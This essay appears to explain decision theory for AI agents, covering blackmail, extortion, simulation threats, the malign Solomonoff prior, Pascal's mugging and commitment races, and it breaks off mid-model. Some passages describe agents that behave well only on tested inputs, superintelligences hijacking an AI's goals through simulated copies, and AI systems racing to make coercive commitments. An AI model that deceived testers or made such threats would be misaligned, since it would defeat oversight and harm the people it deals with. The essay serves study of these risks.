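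Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to switch first from rules like CUPOD to rules like DUPOC. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to switch. It shows that, at least for the proof system it specifies, DUPOC defects against CUPOD and gains 2 points, while CUPOD cooperates and loses 1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must act in opposite ways, and DUPOC must be the one that defects because nobody can exploit it.

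A deal can also depend on a secret. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, two people can start a business that is worth 100 to each. The second person then puts the profits in an account with a four-letter password. If the first person guesses the password, they get 200 and the second ends up with −10. A wrong guess sends the first person to jail, for a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, the first person wouldn't risk a guess, so the business goes ahead. But if the first person can easily simulate the second, they can learn the password and steal the money. The second person expects this and turns down the business, so both miss out on the 100. A better decision rule wouldn't help the second person, because the problem is the leaked password.

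### What commitment repairs

If the traveller could sign an enforceable contract in the desert to pay the driver, a causal agent would sign, because signing would cause the driver to offer the ride. An agent that can rewrite its own code could get the same result by installing a rule to pay, provided the driver can see the change.

But a causal agent sees no point in committing itself to influence a reading that has already happened. Suppose a lender copies an agent's code in March and uses that copy in May to predict whether the agent would repay a loan. Binding itself in April can't affect the March copy, so CDT gives the agent no reason to promise this lender anything. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational.

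Commitments also take foresight and may cost money. The agent has to think of the situation before it arises, find a way to bind itself, and let the other party see the commitment. A traveller who doesn't think about contracts until meeting the driver may have no way to make one. Commitments can also be dangerous, as when both drivers in a game of Chicken visibly bind themselves not to swerve.

### Schwarz's critique

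Causal decision theorists can accept all these calculations and still deny that the rescued traveller should pay. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, starts from the standard view that it is sometimes better to be irrational. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to face anything similar again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because a blackmailer who foresaw a refusal would probably not have tried. Schwarz answers that the blackmail has already happened, so the victim can no longer avoid it. By the same reasoning, the traveller already has the ride and would gain nothing by paying the $1,000. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

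Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better than causal agents. Among agents already facing a blackmailer or looking at a full box, the causal agent leaves with more. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also counts which situations agents get into. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to count this, and that an engineer would. But the engineer's choice of decision theory would still depend on the environment, since someone might set out to punish agents that use FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares regard such cases as unfair, because the agent is punished for its decision procedure and not for what it does. Schwarz replies that there is no neutral test of fairness. A causal theorist can also call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends on box contents that the agent can't control.

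An FDT agent imagines setting the output of its decision procedure in other people as well as in itself, and Schwarz's own counterexample, Procreation, relies on this. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not at all. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have the child. A causal agent in his place stays childless and has a much better life. One commenter objected that FDT makes the man more likely to exist. Schwarz replied that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. Either way, the man accepts a miserable life for the sake of a decision his father made long ago, and a designer might not want an agent to do the same.

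FDT is also difficult to apply, because the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output that it doesn't give. Schwarz objects that we have no good models for supposing something impossible, and that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, some of which must be false.

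Schwarz would rather keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. An agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate with the twin, and one with a strong sense of pride will refuse a blackmailer. A traveller who minds cheating a rescuer more than losing $1,000 will pay the rescuer. But the strength of these feelings limits which deals the agent can get. If the traveller minds breaking its word only as much as losing $5,000, a driver who asks for $10,000 will predict that it won't pay and leave it in the desert, even though it values its life at $1,000,000. Schwarz concedes that his agent would still take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but says that such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. That is less reassuring when the agent is software, because others can copy it and run it to predict what it will do.

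### Designing an agent

An agent's designer chooses its rule before the driver reads it, and so doesn't have to settle whether the rescued traveller acts rationally. It matters more how many of the parties the agent meets can read it, and what their offers are worth. If some drivers read travellers with 99% accuracy and the rest believe every promise, then at the original stakes, building an agent that pays is better when more than about one driver in 980 is a reader. If being left behind cost only $2,000, the threshold would be about 51% of drivers.

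The designer also has to let others check the rule. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a party might hand over fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. Duclaux and colleagues study agents that can see only part of each other. They prove that if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the only stable outcomes (without randomising over programs) are those of the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Their example is an agent that others can test only on certain inputs, which can behave well on those and differently on the rest. To win a driver's trust, a designer would therefore have to show evidence that would look different if the agent were going to keep the money.

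## Threats and unfair demands from real adversaries

The driver in the desert predicts what the traveller will do to find out whether a deal is safe, and someone else might predict what an agent will do to find out whether a threat would work. Extortion is a threat to do something that would also leave the threatener worse off, made only because the threatener expects the target to give in.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

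| | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

If Alice always presses the button when Bob refuses, she gains on average from the threat as long as he is more than one-third likely to pay. If Bob is certain to retaliate with a button of his own that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money, a failed threat costs her $2,500, and she needs him to be more than 71% likely to pay.

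### Extortion and hard bargaining

The last two rows of the table could also describe a trade, since the payment leaves Alice $1,500 and Bob $9,000 better off than if the button were pressed. A seller who overcharges for a medicine that nobody else stocks likewise gives the patient a choice between a costly deal and something much worse. But the patient would have been ill even without the seller, whereas the first row shows that Bob would have kept his $10,000 if Alice had never thought of threatening him.

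Whether a demand is extortion depends on which outcome counts as the default. One possible default, from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, is what each party would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility. Under this default, Alice would have left the button alone. A commenter on Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* points out that a bank's warning that it will repossess a house after missed payments isn't extortion, because repossession gets the bank its money back. But this default gives some odd results, such as counting a law that punishes people for not helping in an emergency as extortion of an egoist, who wouldn't have helped by default.

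The default may also be known to only one party. Suppose a photographer happens to photograph a couple having an affair and offers to sell them the pictures. This is a trade if he would otherwise have sold the pictures to a newspaper, and extortion if he would otherwise have deleted them. He has reason to claim that a newspaper is interested even if none is.

An agent that refuses all extortion therefore needs a good way to identify the default. If it mistakes hard bargains for extortion, it will turn down deals that would have left it better off. A useful test is whether the target gains from being known to refuse. Bob gains because Alice then has no reason to threaten him, but a patient known never to buy medicine gains nothing and stays ill.

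### Retro Blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a wealthy AI system and a researcher who can predict the system's behavior from its source code. The researcher has a computer virus that, once released, will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher is risk-averse and will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay.

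After the release, a causal agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. As in the hitchhiker's case, it would bind itself if it could do so before the researcher got its code.

In Retro Blackmail, however, the researcher works from the agent's original code. The agent has a chance to change itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, and the researcher takes this into account. The researcher is in effect predicting what a copy of the original agent would do with the same chance. A causal agent treats that copy's decision as independent of its own, so it reasons as follows:

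- If the copy would bind itself to refuse, the researcher won't release the virus. Binding myself gains nothing.
- If the copy wouldn't bind itself, the researcher will release the virus. I will then lose $100 million if I can still pay, and $150 million if I have bound myself.

Binding itself therefore never helps and might cost the agent an extra $50 million, so it doesn't do it. The researcher predicts this from the original code and releases the virus. An agent certain that its copy won't bind itself would even pay $49 million to stop someone from installing a rule of refusal in the agent itself.

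An agent that expects the copy to decide as it does will bind itself not to pay, and then the researcher has no reason to release the virus. Soares and Fallenstein add that choosing a whole policy in advance isn't enough. An updateless agent that still treats the copy's decision as independent of its own would also pay. The agent also has to suppose, as FDT does, that the copy's output changes with its own.

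Letting the agent modify itself before the researcher steals anything doesn't help, because the researcher will still predict its behavior from the original code, which the agent can no longer affect. To protect a causal agent, its makers would have to build it from the start to refuse such demands.

### XOR Blackmail

Evidential agents also pay after a threat like the virus has arrived, since by then they know about it. But they can lose money even when nobody threatens them. In XOR Blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares took from the earlier paper, an agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

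1. There are no termites, and the agent will pay.
2. There are termites, and the agent won't pay.

The letter explains all this. For simplicity, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor is never wrong.

An evidential agent that gets the letter reasons that if it pays, there are no termites and it loses only $1,000, whereas if it refuses, there are termites and it loses $1,000,000. So it pays. But paying doesn't keep termites out of the house. Agents that would pay have termites as often as agents that would refuse, and their policy only determines whether they get the letter when the house is fine or when it is infested.

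The numbers in Soares and Fallenstein's original version show how expensive this can be. A trading system thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. The average losses are:

- Agent that refuses: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million
- Agent that pays: $0.6 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million

Refined versions of EDT that recommend smoking in the lesion case don't solve this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares show that an evidential agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly and already knows that it will pay. It refuses only if it starts out certain that it won't pay, because it then can't calculate what paying would be evidence of. An evidential agent that chose its policy before any letter arrived would also refuse, since its choice of policy isn't evidence about termites. A causal agent refuses even if it has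 neither that certainty nor a policy chosen in advance.

The predictor isn't strictly an extortionist, because it never threatens any harm. Agents that act on the news value of their choices pay it because paying would be good news. It can exploit them this way only when there is a frightening rumour that it can check and they can't.

### What refusal gains and costs

If Alice knows that Bob never pays, a threat can only lose her $500, so she has no reason to make one. But some threats may still come. Assuming that threateners always carry out their threats when the target refuses, a policy of refusing is better than a policy of paying if:

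P(threat | refuses) × harm < P(threat | pays) × demand

With the virus, the demand is two-thirds of the harm, so refusing is better if it prevents more than a third of the threats. Bob's $1,000 is only a tenth of what he could lose, so refusing has to prevent more than 90% of the threats against him. Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who predicts very reliably but not infallibly and asks for only $1. If the threatened ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing has to prevent all but one threat in a million. This may be why refusing looks so absurd in his example.

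However, the demand may not stay small. An extortionist who knows that Bob pays whenever paying is cheaper than the threatened harm can ask for $9,900. Refusing is then better if it prevents more than 1% of threats.

Refusing to give in to threats deters some adversaries more than others. Some can't predict whether the target will refuse, and some don't mind the harm they would suffer by carrying out the threat. Others may already have committed themselves to carrying it out. A threatener that follows causal decision theory and has no way to commit itself is less of a worry, because it would have no reason to carry out the threat after a refusal.

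Better prediction doesn't clearly favour the target either. Suppose Alice and Bob can simulate each other perfectly. Alice might leave Bob alone because she foresees that he will refuse, but Bob might equally pay because he foresees that Alice has committed herself to pressing the button. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even in this case. It also mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage. If an AI system can predict humans but they can't predict it, a human can make a commitment and rely on the AI to see it.

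A commenter on Samin's post argues that you should swerve if a boulder rolls towards your car, since the boulder won't respond to your policy. But then extortionists have a reason to make themselves just as unresponsive, for example by sending a representative with no authority to negotiate. Samin answers that an agent should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody put there, or turned into, because they expected people to swerve. This works only if the agent can tell the two apart, and a determined extortionist will try to make that difficult.

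### Graded refusal

Flatly refusing an unfair demand can also be wasteful when a deal could benefit both parties. The standard example is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

A responder who accepts any offer will get very little from a proposer who knows this. One who accepts only $5 or more gives the proposer a reason to offer $5, but gets nothing if the proposer offers $4. Samin describes a policy, which he credits to Yudkowsky, that still earns something from unfair offers. When the proposer demands more than the fair share of $5, the responder accepts with a probability just low enough that the proposer would earn more on average by demanding $5. For example, the responder accepts a demand for $6 with probability just under 5/6, so the proposer earns just under $5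 on average.

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts slightly less often than | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% (always accepts) | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | 83% | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $8 | 62.5% | just under $5 | about $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

The same method works in a game of Chicken where each driver loses 100 points in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 5. Samin takes 2 points each as the fair result, which is what the drivers would average by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If the other driver is committed to going straight, the agent swerves 97% of the time. The other driver then averages 1.85 points, less than the fair 2. The agent loses about 4 points on average, compared with 100 if it never swerved.

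The policy is much harsher against a threat like Alice's, because her fair gain is zero. To leave her with nothing to gain, Bob has to pay slightly less than a third of the time. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average. That's better than the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing, but much worse than paying $1,000. Samin advises refusing outright if the agent doesn't know the threatener's payoffs.

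A proposer can also gain by making repeated offers. If the responder treats each offer separately, the proposer can start by demanding nearly everything and come down a little after each rejection. Even if the responder accepts nothing less than $5 after rejecting one offer, the proposer can demand $9 first, get it 5/9 of the time, and otherwise settle for $5, for an average of about $7.20. Samin suggests rejecting every offer until the proposer won't improve it any further, and randomising only on the last one. As a commenter notes, though, people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as finding that their alternative was worse than they thought. It can be hard to know which offer is the last.

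The two sides may also disagree about what is fair. If the proposer sincerely believes that $6 is its fair share, about one deal in six fails even though nobody is trying to exploit anyone. An agent that changes its idea of fairness after many failures might give others a reason to be stubborn. If it never changes its idea, the failures continue, and another commenter worries that in complicated negotiations this could be almost as bad as never giving in.

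### A demand made before the policy is known

Samin says that the responder should follow the same policy even if the proposer has already committed to a demand, since otherwise proposers would have a reason to commit. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, objects that this assumes the proposer will choose its demand in response to the policy. The responder doesn't adjust its policy to the proposer's demand, because that would make it exploitable. The proposer may reason the same way and commit to a high demand, expecting most responders to comply. Once it has committed, the responder's policy can no longer change the demand.

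The ultimatum game shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a proposer has to commit to a demand before it knows what kind of responder it will meet. Some responders accept anything, and the rest use graded refusal. Demanding $9 earns $9 from the first kind and an average of almost $5 from the second, while demanding $5 earns $5 from both. So even a few responders who accept anything make the $9 demand worthwhile. If the rest refused every unfair demand, the $9 demand would be worthwhile only if more than about 56% of responders accepted anything.

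Graded refusers can get some of this deterrence back by accepting less often. If they accept a demand of $9 only 40% of the time, making that demand pays off only when more than about 26% of responders accept every demand. The lower acceptance rate costs a graded refuser about $0.16 each time it faces a $9 demand.

DiGiovanni doubts the objection that highly capable agents will all work out the same fair policy, because agents may have to bargain over high stakes long before they are that capable. Even if they accept the same decision theory, they may model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence about each other. There may also be no single best way to bargain, since what works depends on whom an agent expects to meet. Two very capable agents with different histories could reasonably learn different habits.

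Another answer is that fair demands are safer, because more kinds of agent will accept them. DiGiovanni agrees and expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to how confidently people rule out such conflict. A commenter on Samin's post adds that some factors may favour targets, such as their ability to cooperate with one another, but others may favour threateners.

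Yudkowsky earlier proposed that two sides with different ideas of fairness gradually accept outcomes that are worse for both. If they can't agree on an outcome worth 100 to each, an agent might next accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98, and so on. The other side does the same from its own starting point, and they should reach agreement short of open conflict. Neither side gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness.

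DiGiovanni grants that this procedure works once both sides agree to it, but says one of them may not want to. He imagines a misaligned AI, Clippy, that expects an aligned one, Friendly, to back down. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly will have less to fear from disagreement and may demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is harder to verify than an ordinary promise.

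### Paying compared with refusing

If Bob pays Alice once and nobody else finds out, he loses $1,000. If others find out, his payment may invite more threats, and he could lose much more. An extortionist who realises that Bob would give up almost everything he has to keep the rest could take that much. Bob can limit these losses by changing his policy, but only if later extortionists can see the change.

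Even if Bob is known to pay, someone may still carry out a threat against him. Several extortionists might threaten him at once and demand more in total than he can pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that such "threat auctions" probably wouldn't work well for the extortionists, because the auctions make a policy of never giving in more attractive.

If Bob refuses and Alice presses the button, he loses $10,000 at once, as much as he would lose by paying $1,000 ten times, and he can't recover it by adopting a better policy. Pressing the button also destroys $10,500, whereas a payment only moves money from Bob to Alice. If Alice had threatened other people because Bob cares about them, they would suffer most of the harm from his refusal.

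## Threats from adversaries who simulate the agent

Alice can threaten Bob because her button reaches his money. An adversary can also put pressure on an agent that it can't reach, from a distant galaxy or even another universe, if it knows enough about the agent to run copies of it. The pressure works as follows:

1. A distant simulator wants the agent to do something, such as spend part of its resources on what the simulator values.
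2. The simulator runs copies of the agent facing this decision, with the same observations as the original.
3. It punishes copies that refuse, or rewards copies that comply.
4. The original works out that someone may be doing this, and can't tell whether it is the original or a copy.
5. It averages over both possibilities and may comply, even though nobody can punish the original.

The simulator never sends a message, so the agent has to work out that the simulator might exist and what it would demand. An agent that never considers this is safe from the threat.

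### Counting the copies

Suppose the agent is sure that a simulator is running N copies, and it thinks it is equally likely to be any of the N + 1 instances. Its credence that it is a copy is then N/(N+1). Complying costs 1 point, and a copy that refuses loses 100 points. The average losses are:

- Comply: 1
- Refuse: 100 × N/(N+1)

Refusing loses the agent an average of 90 points if there are nine copies and 50 if there is one. The agent complies whenever it assigns a probability above 1% to being a copy. An agent that follows causal decision theory does the same, because refusing will cause the punishment if it is a copy.

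It's harder to say what the agent should do if it doubts that the simulator exists. Let s be its initial probability that the simulator exists, and N the number of copies the simulator would run. One method puts the agent's credence that it is a copy at s × N/(N+1), which is never more than s. Another weights each possibility by the number of instances of the agent it contains, which gives a credence of sN/(sN+1). If s is one in a million and N is a million, the first method gives about one in a million and the second gives 50%. Under the second method, even an implausible simulator can make the agent's credence high by running enough copies. Philosophers disagree about which method is right.

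The example also assumes that complying is equally bad for the original and for a copy. Suppose instead that the original would lose a million points by complying, because it controls the future of a real civilisation, while a copy would still lose only 1 point. With nine copies, the agent would now lose about 100,000 points on average by complying and still lose 90 by refusing, so it refuses. The simulator would need more than about 10,100 copies to make the agent comply.

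### Asking whether the copies would exist

In these calculations, the agent treats the simulator's plan as fixed. An agent that chooses a policy in advance considers whether anyone would run the copies if it were going to refuse. Like Alice, a simulator that foresees a refusal has nothing to gain by running the copies.

In the case with nine copies and a demand of 1 point, the total losses across all instances are:

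- The agent complies: 10 × 1 = 10
- The agent refuses and there are no copies: 0
- The agent refuses and the simulator runs the copies anyway: 9 × 100 = 900

If the simulator always runs copies of an agent that complies, refusing is better as long as the simulator runs copies less than about 1.1% of the time when the agent refuses. This condition is hard to satisfy if some simulators have already committed themselves. But if the agent cares only about what happens outside simulations, refusing is always better.

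Roko's basilisk is an argument about such a threat. In 2010, Roko, a user of the forum LessWrong, suggested that a future AI might torture people who had imagined it but hadn't helped to create it. The argument assumes that such an AI will exist, that people today can model it in enough detail for their choices to depend on its choices, that they would give in to the threat, and that the AI would punish people even when this could no longer affect what they did. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains that under CDT, the most popular theory among decision theorists, the AI would have no reason to punish anyone. Some other theories allow an agent to carry out such a threat. But Yudkowsky argued in 2014 that nobody knows enough about a future AI to be blackmailed in this way, and that the AI would rather have people believe in the threat than use resources to carry it out. Most LessWrong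 users rejected the argument, but Yudkowsky banned discussion of it for several years, which led outsiders to think that they had accepted it.

### Changing what the agent believes

An agent can refuse a threat only if it recognises it. Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes an attack that involves no demand. Suppose an AI's goal is to find out what its programmers really want and do it, and it identifies the programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence runs so many copies of the AI that, in most instances, the superintelligence causes the keystrokes. The AI may then conclude that its "programmers" are whatever the superintelligence has put in their place, and work for them.

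According to Yudkowsky, we should expect this to work by default if three conditions hold:

- The AI reasons about what causes its observations, and treats itself as part of the world it is reasoning about.
- It expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to take acausal dependence into account.
- Its goals depend on its beliefs about its surroundings in a way that others can exploit.

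The attacker could gain control of everything the AI would ever control, using relatively little computing power to simulate copies of it. The attacker would do even better if the AI only had to expect the copies, because then the attacker would never have to run them. The AI's own model of the attacker directly causes the harm, so the AI could fall for an attack that nobody is making.

Yudkowsky suggests designing early AI systems not to think about distant superintelligences at all, and giving people a switch whose signal the AI senses directly, without inferring who is pressing it. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* adds that no known task requires a limited AI to think about such minds. But an advanced system would naturally think about them when considering, for example, why we haven't met any aliens, so its designers would have to stop it from pursuing a reasonable question.

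Even an AI that only makes honest predictions could be vulnerable. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* describes a case in which humanity asks an oracle whether to fight an alien civilisation or give in to its demands. The oracle must predict whether the president will approve of the decision ten years later. It reasons that low-compute simulations of this moment may greatly outnumber the real one, and that the simulators probably have values closer to the aliens'. In a simulation, they could show the oracle an approving president if it recommends giving in.

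Suppose the oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in such a simulation, where the president always approves of giving in and never of war. In the real world, the president would have a 95% chance of approving of war and a 20% chance of approving of giving in. The oracle therefore predicts about a 0.1% chance of approval for war and a 99.9% chance for giving in. Humanity gives in, although the real president was much more likely to approve of war.

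The essay's remedy is to weight each possibility by how much depends on the decision there. If the real decision matters a million times as much as a simulated one, the weighted figures are about 95% for war and 20% for giving in. The mistake was to ask only for a probability when humanity cared about the consequences. But the remedy requires someone to judge the stakes in each kind of world, and an agent with the wrong values could badly misjudge them.

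### Manipulating the universal prior

In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more technical argument about the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. This is an idealised way to assign probabilities before seeing any evidence. It considers every computer program in some fixed language and gives shorter programs more weight:

P(x) ∝ Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p that print x

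Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight in the prior. To predict what follows 0101, a reasoner compares the total weight of programs that print 01010 with the total for programs that print 01011. A program's weight doesn't depend on its running time, so a short program that simulates a whole universe can have a lot of weight.

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, describes how the inhabitants of a simulated universe could manipulate predictions made with the Solomonoff prior. Some short programs simulate simple universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple, and realise that what they do affects predictions made with the prior in other universes. They work out where in their universe a short program would most likely read its output, and write accurate predictions there. When someone in another universe relies on the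 prior for an important decision, the inhabitants change the prediction to suit themselves.

A program that predicts accurately and then cheats can be shorter than an honest one because it needs no instruction to cheat. It specifies only the simple universe and where to read the output, and the inhabitants choose what that output is. The honest program has to simulate our universe and also pick out one particular camera or keyboard in it, which may take many bits. If the inhabitants' program is 20 bits shorter, it has about a million times the weight, and past observations don't reduce this advantage because both programs predicted them all correctly.

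Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe with intelligent life, whereas the observations behind an important decision made with the prior would contain at least a million bytes. The inhabitants of such a universe can also concentrate on the users they most want to influence. Both figures are rough guesses, and the conclusion depends on how two unknown program lengths compare.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says he first thought this wasn't an attack, because if the best way of reasoning implies that we are probably in a simulation, perhaps we should believe it. He changed his mind partly because the universal prior doesn't assume that the reasoner is running on a computer. Under the prior, the reasoner's observations might have come from inside a star, so it is a surprising coincidence that they came from a decision-maker. Simulators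 interested in decision-makers would explain that coincidence, but we don't need the explanation because we already know that anything reasoning about our universe is part of it.

It isn't clear that a better decision theory would help. One commenter on Wyeth's essay suggests that an agent could refuse to act on beliefs that simulators had manipulated, which would remove their reason to try. Another replies that an agent needs beliefs before it can choose anything, and that manipulated beliefs would look to it like ordinary facts about the world. The suggestion seems strongest when the agent can identify a particular simulator and what it wants, but is much weaker when the agent only finds that its predictions favour one option.

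### Why the attack may fail

The simulators would need a lot of computing power to work out who uses the prior and for what. Xu answers that they could spread this work over many universes. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so nobody in a computable universe can use it or simulate someone else using it. Anyone who built a practical version would favour fast programs, so a program that simulates billions of irrelevant galaxies would get little weight. A commenter responds that influence doesn't require a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it will decide whom to trust without simulating it.

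Simulators with opposed aims might also cancel each other out, so that none finds the effort worthwhile. Xu replies that one simple universe could have most of the weight, and that different simulators may care about different decisions. Even if simulators in 100 equally influential universes disagreed, each could try with 1% probability and expect about a hundredth of the gains.

Each time an important moment passes and nobody intervenes, the agent should also find it less likely that simulators were going to intervene. But in a reply that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai, who developed UDT, points out that simulators could stop each simulation soon after intervening and start a new one from the history before the intervention. The new simulation would match everything the real agent had seen.

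Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the simulators' universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, and its inhabitants have to care a lot about other universes. A real system could use only an approximation of the prior, and it is unclear whether the argument applies to approximations. The essay about the oracle also concedes that all this probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the medium term.

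More experience might not correct an agent's bad prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to maximise its reward. One such prior makes AIXI nearly certain that departing from some fixed policy will permanently end its reward. As long as AIXI expects enough reward from following the policy, it never departs from it and so never discovers that the belief is false. AIXI then acts as if it had given in to a threat, even though no simulator is involved. Making the agent explore more or be more optimistic about untested actions can reduce the problem.

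### Pascal's mugging

An adversary that seems very unlikely to exist can compensate by threatening a larger loss. An agent that sees a one-in-a-trillion chance that a threat is real will still give in if the threatened loss is more than a trillion times the demand. Pascal's mugging is the extreme case, and it requires neither a simulation nor a skilled predictor.

In EA Forum's account of *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky's original mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, has the mugger make an offer instead. The mugger asks Pascal for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day to him. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is:

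10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal therefore hands over his wallet. As *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* observes, a policy of ignoring threats solves the original version but not Bostrom's, where the mugger offers a trade that would benefit Pascal. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help either, because by Pascal's own figures each mugger leaves him 99 days better off on average, so he should hope to meet more of them. CDT, EDT and UDT can all lead an agent to pay, since each maximises expected value.

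One reply is that Pascal should find larger promises less believable. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that Bostrom's Pascal already reasons this way about money, since he thinks the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. But the probability has to fall fast enough. Pascal keeps his wallet only if he puts the chance of receiving 10¹⁸ days below one in 10¹⁸, which is a hundredth of the chance he gives it.

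The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which makes an agent more sceptical of a claim the more people the agent could affect if the claim were true. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* reports Yudkowsky's objection that an agent might then dismiss such a claim even with enough evidence to take it seriously. In a powerful agent this could itself be disastrous, because some of its decisions really might affect enormous numbers of people.

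The agent could also limit how much it values any outcome. If nothing could be worth more to Pascal than a billion happy days, the mugger's offer would be worth at most a ten-millionth of a day to him. But he would then see no difference between a catastrophe that destroyed a billion happy days and one that destroyed a trillion.

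## Races to commit first

A policy of refusing threats deters only adversaries who take it into account before they commit themselves. Likewise, a threat works only on a target that hasn't already committed to refusing. Each side therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other has done. If both do so, their commitments may conflict, and neither can back down.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight. The payoffs vary by author. In the version used here, each driver loses 100 points in a crash. A driver who swerves lands in a hedge and loses 20, and one who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10.

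| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | Alice −20, Bob −20 | Alice −20, Bob +10 |
| Alice goes straight | Alice +10, Bob −20 | Alice −100, Bob −100 |

Alice does best to go straight if Bob will swerve, and to swerve if he won't. Suppose she throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees it. He must now choose between losing 20 and losing 100, so he swerves and she gains 10. But Bob could have done the same to her, and if both throw out their wheels before either has looked, they crash.

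*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that powerful AI systems could end up like these drivers. The argument concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how their situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats, because it ignores the fact that someone created the danger on purpose.

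Concern for reputation usually keeps agents like this from giving in to threats. A child who hands over lunch money invites more bullying, so even a child who thinks only of consequences may refuse. But sometimes the stakes are too high for reputation to matter, or nobody else is watching. An agent that commits first can then largely control what the other does.

Kokotajlo holds these claims tentatively and doesn't say that disaster is the default outcome, but he thinks the danger could be greater for AI systems than for people. A person can rarely summon a lifelong vow of revenge at will. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she had no way to commit herself to doing it. An AI system might only have to change its code. It might also be able to prove its commitment more easily, and its victims might find it harder to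 retaliate.

### First to commit, last to learn

Who is "first" in such a race depends on what each agent had learned about the other when it committed, and has little to do with clock time. Suppose one AI system fixes its demands in 2030 and another in 2040, and neither knows anything about the other. Neither has won the race, and their demands may clash when they meet in 2050. If the 2030 system had predicted the 2040 system's demands and adjusted to them, the later system would have won.

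An agent can therefore lose a race by thinking about what the other agent will do. Once Alice works out that Bob will go straight, she has a reason to swerve, and Bob may have been counting on that. This pressures both to commit before thinking for long, even though more thought would lead to better commitments. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game by taking the larger share of a pot or letting the pot grow. Both gain if it grows for a long time, but each wants to end the game just before the other does.

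A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay suggests that a driver could wear a blindfold. If Alice can't see whether Bob has thrown out his wheel, he has no reason to throw it out. Kokotajlo answers that putting on a blindfold is much like making a commitment, because Alice is binding herself to act on what she already believes, hoping that Bob will notice and adapt. If both wear blindfolds and each is confident that the other will swerve, they still crash.

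### Dividing a pie of 100

A simple model shows when a party benefits from committing. Two parties must divide a pie worth 100. Before learning anything about each other, each decides whether to commit to taking 60.

- If neither commits, they get 50 each.
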